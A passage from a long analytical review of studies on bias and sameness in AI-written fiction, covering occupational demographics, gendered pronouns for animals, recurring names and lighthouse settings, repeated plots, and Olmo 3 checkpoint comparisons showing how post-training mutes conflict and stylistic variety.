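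Van der Linden and colleagues used Shannon entropy to measure how varied the profiles are within an occupation, which neither column shows. Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each group's share. With two groups, it is 1 for an equal split, 0.47 for a 90–10 split and 0 if everyone belongs to one group. With four groups, the maximum is 2.

The average entropy for sex was 0.66 in the workforce, 0.45 for Gemini, 0.30 for GPT-4 and 0.15 for Mistral. Higher entropy means a more even mix of women and men. For at least half of the occupations, DeepSeek generated profiles of only one sex. The same was true of Mistral.

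For race, GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral had average entropies between 0.62 and 0.83, well below the workforce's 1.31. Gemini almost matched the workforce with 1.26, yet it also had the largest White shift of the four models, at −44.3 points. Entropy depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which group has each one, so a model can match the workforce's entropy with a different racial mix. Gemini also had little variety within some jobs, since 99.9% of its housekeepers and 96% of its cooks were Hispanic.

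*How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar "winner-takes-all quality" in how GPT-4 represents caste and religion. Culturally dominant groups appeared far more often than their population shares would predict. Prompts that encouraged diversity had limited and inconsistent effects.

### Whether a developer could have wanted this pattern

No plausible ideal fits all of van der Linden and colleagues' results. A developer that wanted to match the US workforce would not make White people so rare or housekeepers almost entirely Hispanic. One that wanted equal shares, or greater visibility for minorities, would not remove Black workers from most occupations. A preference for unconventional characters would explain why 59% to 100% of chefs in the profiles are women, compared with 23% in the workforce, but not why the models made truck drivers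 and electricians even more male, and nurses even more female, than they are in reality.

Some parts of the pattern could still be deliberate. A company might want more women among the engineers its model invents, or want men and women in the same job to have the same salary. Salaries were typically equal in the profiles from three of the four models, whereas the median gap across occupations in the labour data is $7,592 in men's favour. But a model that assigns one salary to each occupation would produce equal salaries without any such policy.

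Preference tuning can also make a deliberate change larger than the developer chose. Suppose a developer adds enough examples of women chefs to make them a slight majority. If preference tuning then concentrates the output on the majority, nearly every generated chef will be a woman.

### Animals and the argument against neutrality

A model can also avoid choosing a sex for its character. Finkley, Li and Walsh (*Neutrality Bites*, 2026) studied this with talking animals, whose sex English speakers often leave open. They gave six models a line such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river'" and asked them to continue it for up to three sentences. They varied the animal, the setting and the temperature (which controls the randomness of the output) and collected 23,800 stories. Software then identified the pronouns that referred to the animal.

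Only 2.2% of the stories used feminine pronouns, while 40.6% used masculine ones. In the other 57.2%, the model called the animal "it" or repeated a phrase such as "the pig". Finkley and colleagues took their human baseline from an earlier survey in which 1,327 people completed nearly the same prompt. Of the stories those people wrote, 13.4% used feminine pronouns and 39.9% used masculine ones.

The last column below leaves out the neutral stories and gives the feminine share of the rest.

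| Author of the stories | Neutral or animal name | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
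| People | 46.7% | 39.9% | 13.4% | 25% |

Finkley and colleagues argue that avoiding gender in stories can erase the group it is meant to protect. Across thousands of stories, nearly all the animals that do have a gender are masculine, so a child who reads many of them will meet plenty of male heroes and almost no female ones, even though each story looks fair on its own. They consider this harmful because fiction affects who readers think belongs in the world, whether or not those readers are looking for characters like themselves. They want developers to distribute genders more evenly across characters instead of suppressing gendered language.

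The numbers are strong evidence that feminine animals are rare, but weaker evidence that neutral wording is the reason. People completed only the river version of the prompt, for which the models used feminine pronouns in 2.8% of stories and masculine ones in 31.6%. If neutral wording had replaced both kinds of pronoun in proportion, the remaining gendered animals would have split as they did in the human stories, with about 8.7% feminine and 25.7% masculine. The models therefore also favored masculine pronouns more than people did. Olmo 3, the most neutral model, came closest to people in how it split its gendered animals. GPT-5.1 was the least neutral, and its additional gendered animals were nearly all masculine. Making models less neutral would not bring feminine characters back unless the models also chose "she" over "he" more often.

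"It" is also an ordinary pronoun for a pig. The people in the survey avoided gender in almost half of their stories, and a three-sentence completion may not need a pronoun at all. A writer can avoid giving a plumber a gender by using "they", but the models used "they" for a single animal in only two of the 23,800 stories, so we can't tell from these results how the models would use it for a human character.

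The human baseline has limits too. The respondents were readers of *The Pudding*, an online data-journalism publication, who answered an invitation on social media or by email that offered a chance of free merchandise. These volunteers may think about gender in fiction more or less than most people do. They were also told, as a cover story, that the research was about predictions, while the models were not. A different sample could give a figure above or below 13.4%, but it would have to be much lower to match the models' 2.8%.

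### How the characters are described

Counting women does not show whether a model describes them the same way as men. Mickel and colleagues generated personas and biographies without specifying a sex until they had at least 100 women and 100 men for each occupation and prompt. This took about 1,000 runs on average, and they dropped occupations in which one sex made up less than 10% of the output. They then identified the words that were significantly more common for one sex, and did the same for a separate set of texts in which they had requested a woman or a man.

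Mickel and colleagues used numerical representations of word meaning to compare how models described people when the prompt specified a gender and when it didn't. In every occupation and model they could test, the words for women who appeared by default were closer to the words for requested women than to those for requested men, and the words for men who appeared by default were likewise closer to those for requested men. This match grew stronger from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini, as the share of women rose. Across many occupations, words related to empathy, yoga, passion, diversity and advocacy were more common for women, and words related to sports and basketball were more common for men. The researchers warn that if a developer adds women without changing the descriptions, the model produces more stereotyped women.

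The results do not consistently follow traditional stereotypes. In the first version of the paper, Mickel and colleagues found that words about family were more strongly associated with men. They had no human-written biographies for comparison, so the study cannot show whether the models exaggerated, reduced or copied the differences that exist between real biographies of male and female engineers. Mickel and colleagues treat any significant difference as a sign of remaining bias, which makes sense if the target is identical descriptions. Someone who wanted the model to reflect existing biographies would need a different test.

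Generated stories also differ with the sex of the listener specified in the prompt. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda et al., 2026) analysed 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models, using pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the story was for a son or a daughter. Stories for sons put more emphasis on agency, such as acting and achieving, and less on communion, meaning warmth and connection with others.

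A character's role can matter even more than the words around it. Shieh and colleagues ran some of their 2023 prompts with a second character who needed help, such as a struggling student mentored by a star student. Names common among minorities became much more frequent, mostly for the person in need. Across the five models, Maria was the struggling student 13,580 times and the star 364 times, while John was the struggling student 3,005 times and the star 5,239 times. Shieh and colleagues add in an extended abstract that Claude 2.0 cast Juan as the struggling student 1,380 times and as the star once. An audit that only counted characters with Hispanic names would have recorded the increase as better representation.

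### Inferring causes from finished models

Several of these teams suggest that post-training produced the female majority. Chen and colleagues tried to check this by running their prompt on GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, before developers widely used SFT and RLHF. Men were the main characters in 82% of its stories. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which had extensive post-training, wrote mostly about women.

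This is weak evidence because post-training is only one of many differences between the models. GPT-2 XL is far smaller and was trained on a different, older corpus, which could itself change the sex of characters. It is also a base model, so it may not always have responded to the prompt with a story, and any name it produced may have little to do with how it would name a character in one. The right comparison for GPT-4o is its own base model, which OpenAI has not released. Even that comparison would only show that something in post-training had changed the shares, without separating the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning, or a company's policy from its raters' tastes.

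Van der Linden and colleagues instead suspect shared sources, such as overlapping web data and widespread associations between jobs and groups, because four models from companies in three countries had similar distortions. But similar results can come from any stage of training. Companies may give raters similar instructions, or train on text from other companies' models. Where Gemini differs from the rest, van der Linden and colleagues point to Google's documented efforts to increase diversity, but the document they cite is about Gemini's image generator and does not establish how Google trained the text model.

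Kazemi and colleagues provide a closer comparison, between two models that share a base architecture: UlizaLlama3, for Swahili speakers, and N-ATLaS, for Nigerian languages. On a scale from −2 (male) to +2 (female), N-ATLaS's output shifted 0.75 towards male when it generated media instead of answering directly, while UlizaLlama3's shifted 0.26 towards female. UlizaLlama3's developer, a health organisation, had fine-tuned it on conversations that came mostly from pregnant women and new mothers. If those conversations caused the difference, the organisation changed the sex of fictional characters without intending to. But the models also differ in language and in the rest of their training data, so this one pair is not enough to establish the cause.

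GPT-4o appears in two of the audits. When Chen and colleagues asked it for characters with occupations, it wrote mostly about women, but in the other audit 40.2% of its animals were masculine and only 2.8% feminine. A general tendency to choose "she" over "he" therefore doesn't explain the increased number of women. Company policy, raters' tastes and the corpus all remain possible causes.

Developers could rule out some of these explanations by publishing their training methods. Mickel and colleagues say they cannot confirm why GPT-4o-mini writes about women more often than GPT-3.5 because OpenAI has not disclosed enough about its training. In a footnote to the paper's first version, they say they believe, based on personal communication, that commercial developers already knew about the female majority. If so, the companies had a chance to correct it, but this does not show that they intended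 it.

Finkley and colleagues tested only the finished version of Olmo 3 7B. Because the model is open, outside researchers could also give each earlier checkpoint the same line about the bear and see when "it" became the usual pronoun.

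## Corpus studies: recurring names, settings and plots, and their sources

Olmo 3's training data is public, so researchers can search it for characters that recur in the model's writing. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) searched for a lighthouse keeper called Elias and found that he was rare in every source they checked.

### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

Hamilton and Mimno asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small Olmo reasoning model for stories without specifying any content. They ran five prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", 1,000 times each per model, which produced 20,000 stories totalling 12.8 million words. Another model then extracted the characters' first names, the settings and the occupations. From the words that at least two of the four models used, Hamilton and Mimno selected the 11 that recur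 most across the stories. At least one of these 11 words appears in 88.3% of the stories.

"Lighthouse" appears in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1%, "Elias" in 26.5%, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. The other six words on the list are occupations, such as clockmaker, baker and librarian, and each appears in 2% to 7% of the stories. With 50 more words, the list covers 98% of the stories. More than half of Claude's stories are titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

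All four models often wrote about lighthouses, but the names "Elias", "Mara" and "Elara" each came mostly from one model. Gemini used "Elias" 10,752 times per million words, while Claude used it 9 times. GPT used "Mara" 10,718 times per million words, while Gemini used it 0.5 times. Olmo used "Elara" 6,626 times per million words.

Elias is a man's name, while Mara and Elara are usually women's names, so Gemini's named characters on these prompts could be mostly men and GPT's mostly women. Hamilton and Mimno did not count characters by sex.

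Full names can suggest an ethnicity too. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) reports that Gemini used the name Aris Thorne 93% of the time and GPT used Elara Voss 23% of the time. Claude had a fixed couple who appeared together 23% of the time. Such names have spread to the web. One clinic's site lists Elena Vasquez, Amara Okonkwo and Sarah Chen as its staff, with stock photographs as their portraits. An audit that inferred ethnicity from names could record an ethnically varied cast even if the model kept reusing the same three names.

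### The search for Elias

Models might write about men called Elias simply because human authors often do. To check, Hamilton and Mimno searched 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021 and 272,600 stories posted on a Reddit forum for writing exercises. They also searched Olmo 3's pretraining and post-training data, using an automatic classifier to separate fiction from other text. The classifier identified 78,958 stories in the post-training data. The table gives the rates per million words.

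| Text | Elias | Mara | Elara | Lighthouse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories by all four models | 2,428 | 5,200 | 1,221 | 3,005 |
| Stories by Olmo alone | 893 | 85 | 6,626 | 1,959 |
| Published novels | 2.7 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Reddit stories | 1.25 | 2.8 | 0.03 | 3.0 |
| Olmo 3 pretraining data, fiction | 4.0 | 8.7 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Olmo 3 post-training data, fiction | 52.7 | 21.7 | 108 | 10.1 |

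The models used "Elias" about 900 times as often as the novelists did. The rate in post-training stories is closest, but the four models' rate is still 46 times higher. For Olmo, the only one of the four whose training data Hamilton and Mimno could search, the ratio is 17. In a test, a quarter of the passages the classifier labelled as fiction were something else, but errors of that size couldn't overturn a difference this large.

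Rates per million words count every mention, so one long novel about a character named Elias can raise the figure for a whole collection. Counting the stories that include the name avoids this problem and gives an even larger gap. Elias appears in 50 of the 272,600 Reddit stories, or about 0.02%, compared with 26.5% of the generated ones. However, the Reddit writers were responding to premises that other people had posted, and few of those premises suit a story set in a lighthouse. Asking thousands of people for "a story", with no other instructions, would give a closer comparison.

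Hamilton and Mimno then counted the post-training stories that contain any of the 11 words. They found at least one of the words in 3.0% of the 68,674 stories in the SFT data, 8.0% of the 6,876 in the DPO data and 10.9% of the 3,408 in the reinforcement learning data. They give the total as 3,053 of 78,958, or just under 4%, although their counts for the three stages add up to 3,010.

In the abstract, Hamilton and Mimno write that the words occur in preference data that all current models have probably used, which suggests a source. But in the body, they conclude that the words' frequency in published fiction, pretraining data or post-training data cannot explain how often the models use them. The conclusion in the body is better supported. The words are more common in the DPO stories than in the SFT stories, but 92% of the DPO stories contain none of them, and the paper gives no evidence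 about what data Anthropic, Google or OpenAI used.

### How a few examples could become the default

The choice of denominator may explain part of the puzzle. About three quarters of the post-training stories derive from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Users in those conversations often asked for particular characters, and the most common topics include fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons. A model learns little from a story about a named cartoon character about whom to invent when the user names nobody. The share of lighthouse stories among answers to prompts as open as "Write a story" is more relevant, and it could be far above 4%. Hamilton and Mimno break the stories down by dataset but not by how much the prompt specified. The share is 20.4% in one dataset of instructions with several constraints, compared with 2.6% in WildChat.

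Hamilton and Mimno's 8.0% for DPO is also based only on the preferred answer in each pair. If the rejected answers mention lighthouses just as often, the pairs don't generally train the model to write about them. If the rejected answers almost never do, even a small number of pairs could have a large effect, because preference tuning magnifies small differences. Counting the words in the rejected answers would be an easy way to find out.

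The order of the names is some evidence that they come from post-training. Mara is the most common of the three in the pretraining fiction and Elara the least, but the order is reversed in both the post-training stories and Olmo's own output. The gaps between the names are also wider in the output than in the post-training stories. Elara goes from 2.0 to 7.4 times as common as Elias, and Elias goes from 2.4 to 10.5 times as common as Mara. Raising the post-training rates to a power of about 2.7 would produce both changes fairly closely. Preference tuning can sharpen a distribution in this way, for example because raters prefer familiar text. But three names are too few to establish a rule, and Hamilton and Mimno selected these because models overuse them. The lighthouse is harder to explain, since it is only about twice as common in the post-training stories as in novels.

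"Elara" is almost absent from the human-written stories, so earlier chatbots, such as the one that wrote WildChat's replies, probably supplied many of the examples. This would explain how the name reached Olmo, but not why an earlier model began using it.

Hamilton and Mimno speculate about the rest and leave the question to future work. Many of the post-training stories contain adult content or crude humour, and many others use copyrighted characters. Alignment training may teach a model to avoid both, which would leave harmless stories about lighthouse keepers as the safest examples to follow. One test would be to remove the unsafe stories, repeat the post-training and see whether the defaults become more varied. Another would be to remove only the 3,053 stories. If Hamilton and Mimno are right, another quiet occupation in another picturesque place should then become the default.

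Something similar already happens when users try to remove names through the prompt. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages. They measured concentration as the probability that two characters drawn at random from a set of stories share a first name:

collision probability = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

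Here cᵢ is the number of characters with name i, and N is the number of named characters. The average was 7.3% under an ordinary prompt, as if the names were drawn from about 14 equally common ones. Given a list of names to avoid, the models stopped using those names and began to repeat others. The lists also pushed the models towards invented names and more than halved the share of names that appear in civil registries.

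A different method worked much better. The model first writes the story with placeholders for the characters, then proposes five sets of names and gives a probability for each. A program picks a set, favouring those whose names have appeared less often in the model's earlier stories, and updates its count of the names used. This reduced the collision probability to 0.4%, equivalent to drawing from about 250 equally common names, and the names stayed nearly as realistic as before. The placeholders and multiple proposals produced most of the improvement even without the count. The models could therefore produce many more names than they normally used.

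Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe Hamilton and Mimno's work as an end-to-end attribution of the lighthouse pattern to its source documents. This claim is stronger than Hamilton and Mimno's own conclusion. They found documents that contain the pattern but did not show that Olmo would write differently without those documents.

### One plot for 236 countries

Plots are harder to count than names and settings, because two stories can share a plot without sharing many words. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, asking for a "potential" American story, a "potential" Norwegian story and so on. The stories had fjords for Norway and olive trees for Palestine, but usually the same plot. Someone lives in a small town or returns to one, finds that it has lost touch with its traditions, and fixes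 this by organising the community, often with a festival. The stories contain almost no romance.

The stories' titles vary little. Of the 50 American stories, 23 have titles beginning with "The Last Train", and 14 of those are called "The Last Train Home". Twenty of the 50 Norwegian stories are called "The Whispering Pines". Rettberg and Wigers point out that the best-known Norwegian folktales have nearly the opposite plot, in which Askeladden (the Ash Lad) leaves home, outwits his opponents and wins a princess and half a kingdom without looking back.

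They see a closer match in American television. A New York Times analysis of 424 films from Hallmark, a company known for sentimental romances, found that 40% had a heroine who returns to the small town where she grew up. Summaries of such films are probably in the training data, but so are summaries of thrillers and war films. As with Elias, finding a plausible source does not explain why the model draws on it more than on other sources.

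Rettberg and Wigers consider safety training as another possible cause. In the Palestinian stories, soldiers sometimes appear, but the characters respond by planting trees, painting murals or holding vigils. The Israeli stories mention war less, and their villains are often property developers or masked vandals. Developers filter violent pages out of the training data and train models to refuse some violent requests, and either practice could make war stories milder. Averaging over many texts could do the same. Rettberg and Wigers think both probably contributed, but they had no access to OpenAI's data or to an earlier checkpoint.

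The wording of the request may have mattered too. The two researchers suggest that a person asked for "a Norwegian story" might also write about heritage, since the request mentions only nationality. They identified the common plot by reading stories from a selection of countries, so they did not measure what percentage of the 11,800 stories follow it. They also collected no human-written stories for the same prompt.

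### Comparisons with human plots

In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) compared models with human authors who started from the same opening. In one example, they gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short Franz Kafka story, in which a man who is late for a train asks a policeman the way. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. GPT-4's policeman did nothing like this in any of 100 continuations. He told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 of the continuations mentioned a bakery.

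Most people would probably also have the policeman give directions, and Kafka's ending is famous because it is so strange. The repeated bakery is more informative because nothing in the opening calls for one.

To measure repetition in general, Xu and colleagues divided each story into short segments. They stopped the story at every earlier point j, had a model write 20 continuations from there, and used GPT-4 to check how many contained the same event as segment i. Calling that share pᵢⱼ, the uniqueness of the segment is

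score = −Σ 0.9ʲ ln(pᵢⱼ) / Σ 0.9ʲ

with both sums running over the earlier stopping points. An event that keeps turning up in the continuations gets a low score, especially if the model produces it from the opening alone. In one human-written story, a note reading "DUCK!" appears under every door in a building. The neighbours' puzzled conversation scores 3.00. The ending, in which the last neighbour emerges with a note that reads "Goose", scores 13.82.

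Across 100 prompts from Reddit stories and television episode summaries, human plots scored well above those of GPT-4 and Llama 3. A model's plots might look predictable only because the same model wrote the continuations, so Xu and colleagues scored some of Llama's stories against continuations by GPT-4. The scores rose by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit stories, while the gap between Llama and the human authors was more than 6. The two models therefore repeat each other's plots as well as their own. The study did not measure how often people repeat one another, because it had one human story per prompt and no human continuations to compare it with.

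In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) used newer models and much longer stories. They had a model infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Gemini 3 Flash then labelled all the stories, including its own, by answering 304 questions about each, mostly about plot, characters and structure. Some of the largest differences are below.

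| Feature of the story | Human authors | Five models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| Resolution through understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 59% | 38% |
| Bodily sensations convey emotion | 38% | 81% |

Human stories also jump around in time more and leave their endings ambiguous more often. These are differences in the average. The distance between the average human story and a model's average story was 1.6 times the typical distance between two models. Human stories were also more varied, with a spread around their own average about 22% wider than that of the models' stories. Making a model's stories more varied would therefore not be enough to make them resemble human ones, because their average is also different.

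Some of the difference may come from how Russell and colleagues built the comparison. A prompt inferred from a finished story can leave out its subplots, and nothing in the prompt would then lead a model to include them. The human stories came from published anthologies, so editors had selected them, perhaps for the ambiguity and complexity that the models' stories lack. A comparison with unpublished amateur fiction might show smaller gaps.

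Not all models default to cheerful stories. In Russell and colleagues' study, Gemini labelled the settings of 88% of its own stories bleak and oppressive, in sharp contrast to GPT-4o-mini's nostalgic small towns. The two studies used different models and prompts, and a premise taken from a dark published story will naturally lead to a darker setting than a bare request. Despite these differences, the stories in both studies resolve neatly.

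Models may write these similar plots partly because they give more weight to how a story sounds than to what happens in it. In *Style over Story* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2025), six models selected from a list of 200 instructions for writing a story. They chose instructions about style 1.67 times as often as instructions about events. Among the instructions about characters, they chose those about motives nearly three times as often as those about cultural identity. This is only a hint about the cause, because what a model chooses from a list may not predict what it writes without one.

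All of these studies examined finished models, so they cannot show whether post-training made the plots flatter.

### Models trained on one decade's bestsellers

Frequency in the training text may not explain Elias, but text can still change who appears in a model's output. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) collected 593 bestselling novels published between 1950 and 2019. They made seven versions of each of three post-trained chat models, training each version further on the novels of a single decade. They gave the models sentences to complete, such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is...", and collected 50 answers to each.

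In answers from the version trained on novels from the 1950s, 8% of the chief executives were women, compared with 22% for the version trained on novels from the 2010s. Same-sex partners appeared in none of the answers from the 1980s version and in 10% of those from the 2000s version. Each version started from the same model and went through the same training procedure, so any real difference between decades has to come from the books. The study is therefore better evidence of cause than a comparison between two companies' chatbots.

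The samples are small, however. The rise from 8% to 22% is from 4 answers in 50 to 11, and chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in ten. The rise was also not steady, with 4% in both the 1960s and the 1980s. The decline in male chief executives, from 60% with the 1950s novels to 36% with those of the 1990s, is somewhat stronger evidence. The two shares do not add up to 100% because many answers did not clearly describe either a man or a woman.

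The order of training also limits what the result shows. Madhusudan and colleagues trained each model on the novels after post-training, so the novels influenced it last. In a commercial chatbot, post-training comes last and may override what the model learned from novels during pretraining. The study therefore supports the view that developers can change characters' demographics by choosing different example texts, even when they choose those texts for another reason. It doesn't show how much of the pretraining distribution remains in a finished chatbot.

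### A dispute over one story

Readers can easily find a cause for a pattern that may not exist, as in an online argument about Claude Sonnet 4.5. A writer gave the model all of their fiction, asked for a story in the same style and posted the result on a forum. The male narrator has an ex-boyfriend, and another character has a wife. One reader asked whether the model had learned this from fan fiction, while another thought Claude had included same-sex couples for diversity.

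The disagreement continued in a separate discussion, where one participant blamed a preference for diversity at AI companies and in Western training data. Another replied that same-sex romance is very common in stories that are easy to find online, and cited a fan fiction archive where nine of the ten most popular pairings are between men, each with more than 40,000 stories. The first participant then asked Claude for a new story in the same writer's style. Neither that story nor those from DeepSeek, Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 contained a gay couple, and the participant concluded that the bias had somehow been eliminated.

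A single story cannot show that there was a bias to eliminate. If one in ten of the model's stories had a same-sex couple, seeing one in the first story and none in the next would be unremarkable. The first request also included the writer's own fiction, and one reader noticed that the model had reused a character from it, so the couples may have come from the prompt rather than the model's defaults. To find out, someone would have to run the original request many times, with and without the writer's stories.

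Even a confirmed increase would not show that fan fiction was the cause. Olmo 3's post-training data is full of fan fiction, yet its default story is about a lighthouse keeper. A theme's popularity in the training text is therefore not enough to make it a default.

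## Checkpoint comparisons: which training stage changes the stories

Researchers can find out which training stage changed a model's stories by comparing checkpoints that the developer saved after each stage. Successive checkpoints of one model share the same architecture, size and pretraining, whereas separately built models, such as GPT-2 XL and GPT-4o, differ in much more than post-training. If both checkpoints receive the same prompt many times, and women make up 10% of the plumbers at one checkpoint and 40% at the next, something in the training between them caused the change.

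Comparing checkpoints doesn't identify what within a training stage changed the stories. Each stage combines a training method with a dataset and many settings, and its effect may depend on what earlier stages did to the model. Few developers release intermediate checkpoints, so the two most detailed studies of stories both use Olmo 3.

### Four checkpoints continue the same stories

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 continue human-written stories: the base model and the copies saved after SFT, DPO and RLVR. They used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, a magazine known for literary fiction; 230 from a series of writing workshops; and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences, had every checkpoint write five continuations from each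 cut, and compared these with the author's own continuation.

The team measured theme, emotion and style. For theme, they used software to represent each sentence's meaning as a list of numbers, calculated the distance between neighbouring sentences, and divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. The result is high when an author stays on one subject for several sentences and then jumps to another, and low when the author moves on by equal steps. For emotion, a classifier labelled each sentence, with "conflict" covering anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust. For style, they measured how much the writing varied from story to story, with the human stories set to 1. The table gives the results for the New Yorker stories.

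| Author of the continuation | Unevenness of topic jumps | Conflict | Surprise or curiosity | Neutral | Variety of style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human authors | 0.104 | 20.0% | 21.0% | 28.7% | 1.00 |
| Base model | 0.096 | 46.7% | 32.5% | 13.2% | 6.03 |
| After SFT | 0.089 | 10.6% | 26.0% | 35.0% | 0.84 |
| After DPO | 0.081 | 8.4% | 13.6% | 43.1% | 0.49 |
| After RLVR | 0.081 | 7.7% | 13.0% | 45.1% | 0.52 |

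Conflict falls mostly between the base model and SFT. Surprise and curiosity fall mainly at the DPO stage, where their share drops by almost half. RLVR changes very little.

The finished model's jumps between sentences are more even in size than the human writers', but slightly larger on average, so the model doesn't move through a story more slowly. Shuffling the sentences of a human continuation lowers the unevenness of its jumps from 0.104 to about 0.081, the same value as the finished model's sentences in their original order.

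The stories do not become more cheerful either. Fear and nervousness appear in 10.3% of the finished model's sentences, compared with 8.0% of the human ones, and sadness and loss in 10.9%, compared with 8.6%. Warmth is slightly rarer than in the human text. The characters get frightened and sad but rarely angry, much as in GPT-4o-mini's Palestinian stories, where people respond to soldiers by planting trees.

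Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a workshop story in which a painted room seems to cross into real life and the painter then wakes up. The base model continues with "Something was terribly wrong." In the finished model's version, the painter "sat up slowly, joints creaking, but felt strangely refreshed".

The three sources also became hard to tell apart. In the human continuations, conflict, surprise and curiosity together make up 41.0% of sentences in the New Yorker stories, 26.5% in the workshop stories and 23.2% on StoryStar. In the finished model's continuations, the figures are 20.7%, 19.5% and 17.3%. The model drifted back towards its default even though it was given at least 40% of each story and told to keep the text's tone, style and voice.

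### The base model is not a human baseline

Later training can bring a model's stories closer to human writing, so the base model shouldn't be treated as a record of how people write. In the New Yorker continuations, the base model had more than twice as much conflict as the human authors, so the drop at the next stage was a move toward the human rate. For surprise, curiosity and conflict combined, the checkpoint after SFT was closest to the human figure, at 36.6% compared with 41.0%. DPO then took the model further away, to 22.0%.

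Li and colleagues suggest that the base model's excess comes from how common emotionally intense genres are on the web. That may explain the surprise and curiosity, which exceeded the human level for all three sources. It explains the conflict less well, because the base model was close to the human authors for the other two sources, with 12.2% against 11.2% for the workshop stories and 9.7% against 9.9% for StoryStar.

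The sampling settings may be part of the reason. The team used a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely words more common than they would be under the model's unadjusted probabilities. The base model's New Yorker continuations averaged about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 for the human authors. Such text may be incoherent in places, and a classifier trained on ordinary literary sentences could easily mislabel it.

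The temperature also keeps the base model's row from exactly matching the pretraining distribution. Sampling from that distribution requires a temperature of exactly 1 and no other restrictions on which words the model can choose. Someone who wants generated stories to match it therefore can't use these percentages as the target.

### Whether this is only good editing

Perhaps post-training edits a base model's overwritten prose as a human editor would, by cutting excess emotion, smoothing abrupt changes of subject and making the style consistent. Li and colleagues give two replies to this objection.

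The paper claims that post-training overshoots, leaving the finished Olmo 3 model further from human levels of emotion than the base model was, in the opposite direction. Its figures show the overshoot, but the finished model ends up further away only for neutral sentences, where the base model is 15.5 percentage points below the human authors and the finished model is 16.4 points above. For conflict, the base model is 26.7 points too high and the finished model is 12.3 points too low, so the finished model is closer. The same is true of surprise and curiosity.

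The overshoot may also be specific to Olmo 3. The team compared the base and finished versions of three other models, but not the stages in between. The next table gives the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity in the New Yorker continuations. The human figures differ slightly because each comparison used a different subset of stories.

| Model | Base version | Finished version | Human authors |
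| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.6% | 38.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 35.3% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.1% | 32.8% | 33.1% |

All three finished models came within about two points of the human authors. Post-training reduced emotional intensity in every family, but only Olmo 3 ended far below the human level.

The other reply is stronger, because professional editing produces the stories in *The New Yorker*, and post-training moved Olmo 3's style away from them. The distance between the model's style and that of the magazine's authors roughly doubled, from 0.25 in the base model to 0.52 in the finished one, while its distance from the workshop stories fell from 0.09 to 0.02. If post-training is a kind of editing, it turns literary fiction into competent amateur fiction. Some readers may prefer the result, but the study didn't test readers, and Li and colleagues make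 no claim about which continuations are better.

### The prompt also changes between the base model and SFT

Li and colleagues gave the base model only the beginning of the story, because base models do not reliably follow requests. They gave the other three checkpoints the same beginning and an instruction to continue it, formatted as a chat. Any difference between the base model and the SFT checkpoint could therefore come from the training, the instruction or the chat format.

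To estimate the instruction's effect, the team ran the base model again with the instruction placed before the story as plain text. The instruction made the themes of the New Yorker continuations slightly more uneven, while training made them more even. It also reduced the combined share of three emotions, conflict, surprise and curiosity, from 79.0% to 68.9%, still far above the 36.5% after SFT.

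For style, however, the instruction alone cut variety on the New Yorker stories from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70. (This test used a different scale from the main results, so the figures don't match the table above.) The SFT checkpoint scored 0.52, so the instruction alone produced more than nine tenths of the apparent effect of SFT on style. With the workshop and StoryStar stories, the instruction made almost no difference. The test left out the chat format, which could account for some of the remaining gap.

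The comparisons from SFT onwards don't have this problem, because those three checkpoints received identical prompts. They show that DPO has a large effect of its own. The variance in style among a checkpoint's five continuations of the same opening was 83% of the base model's after SFT and 37% after DPO. RLVR then raised it slightly, to 43%.

### Sixteen stories from the same prompt

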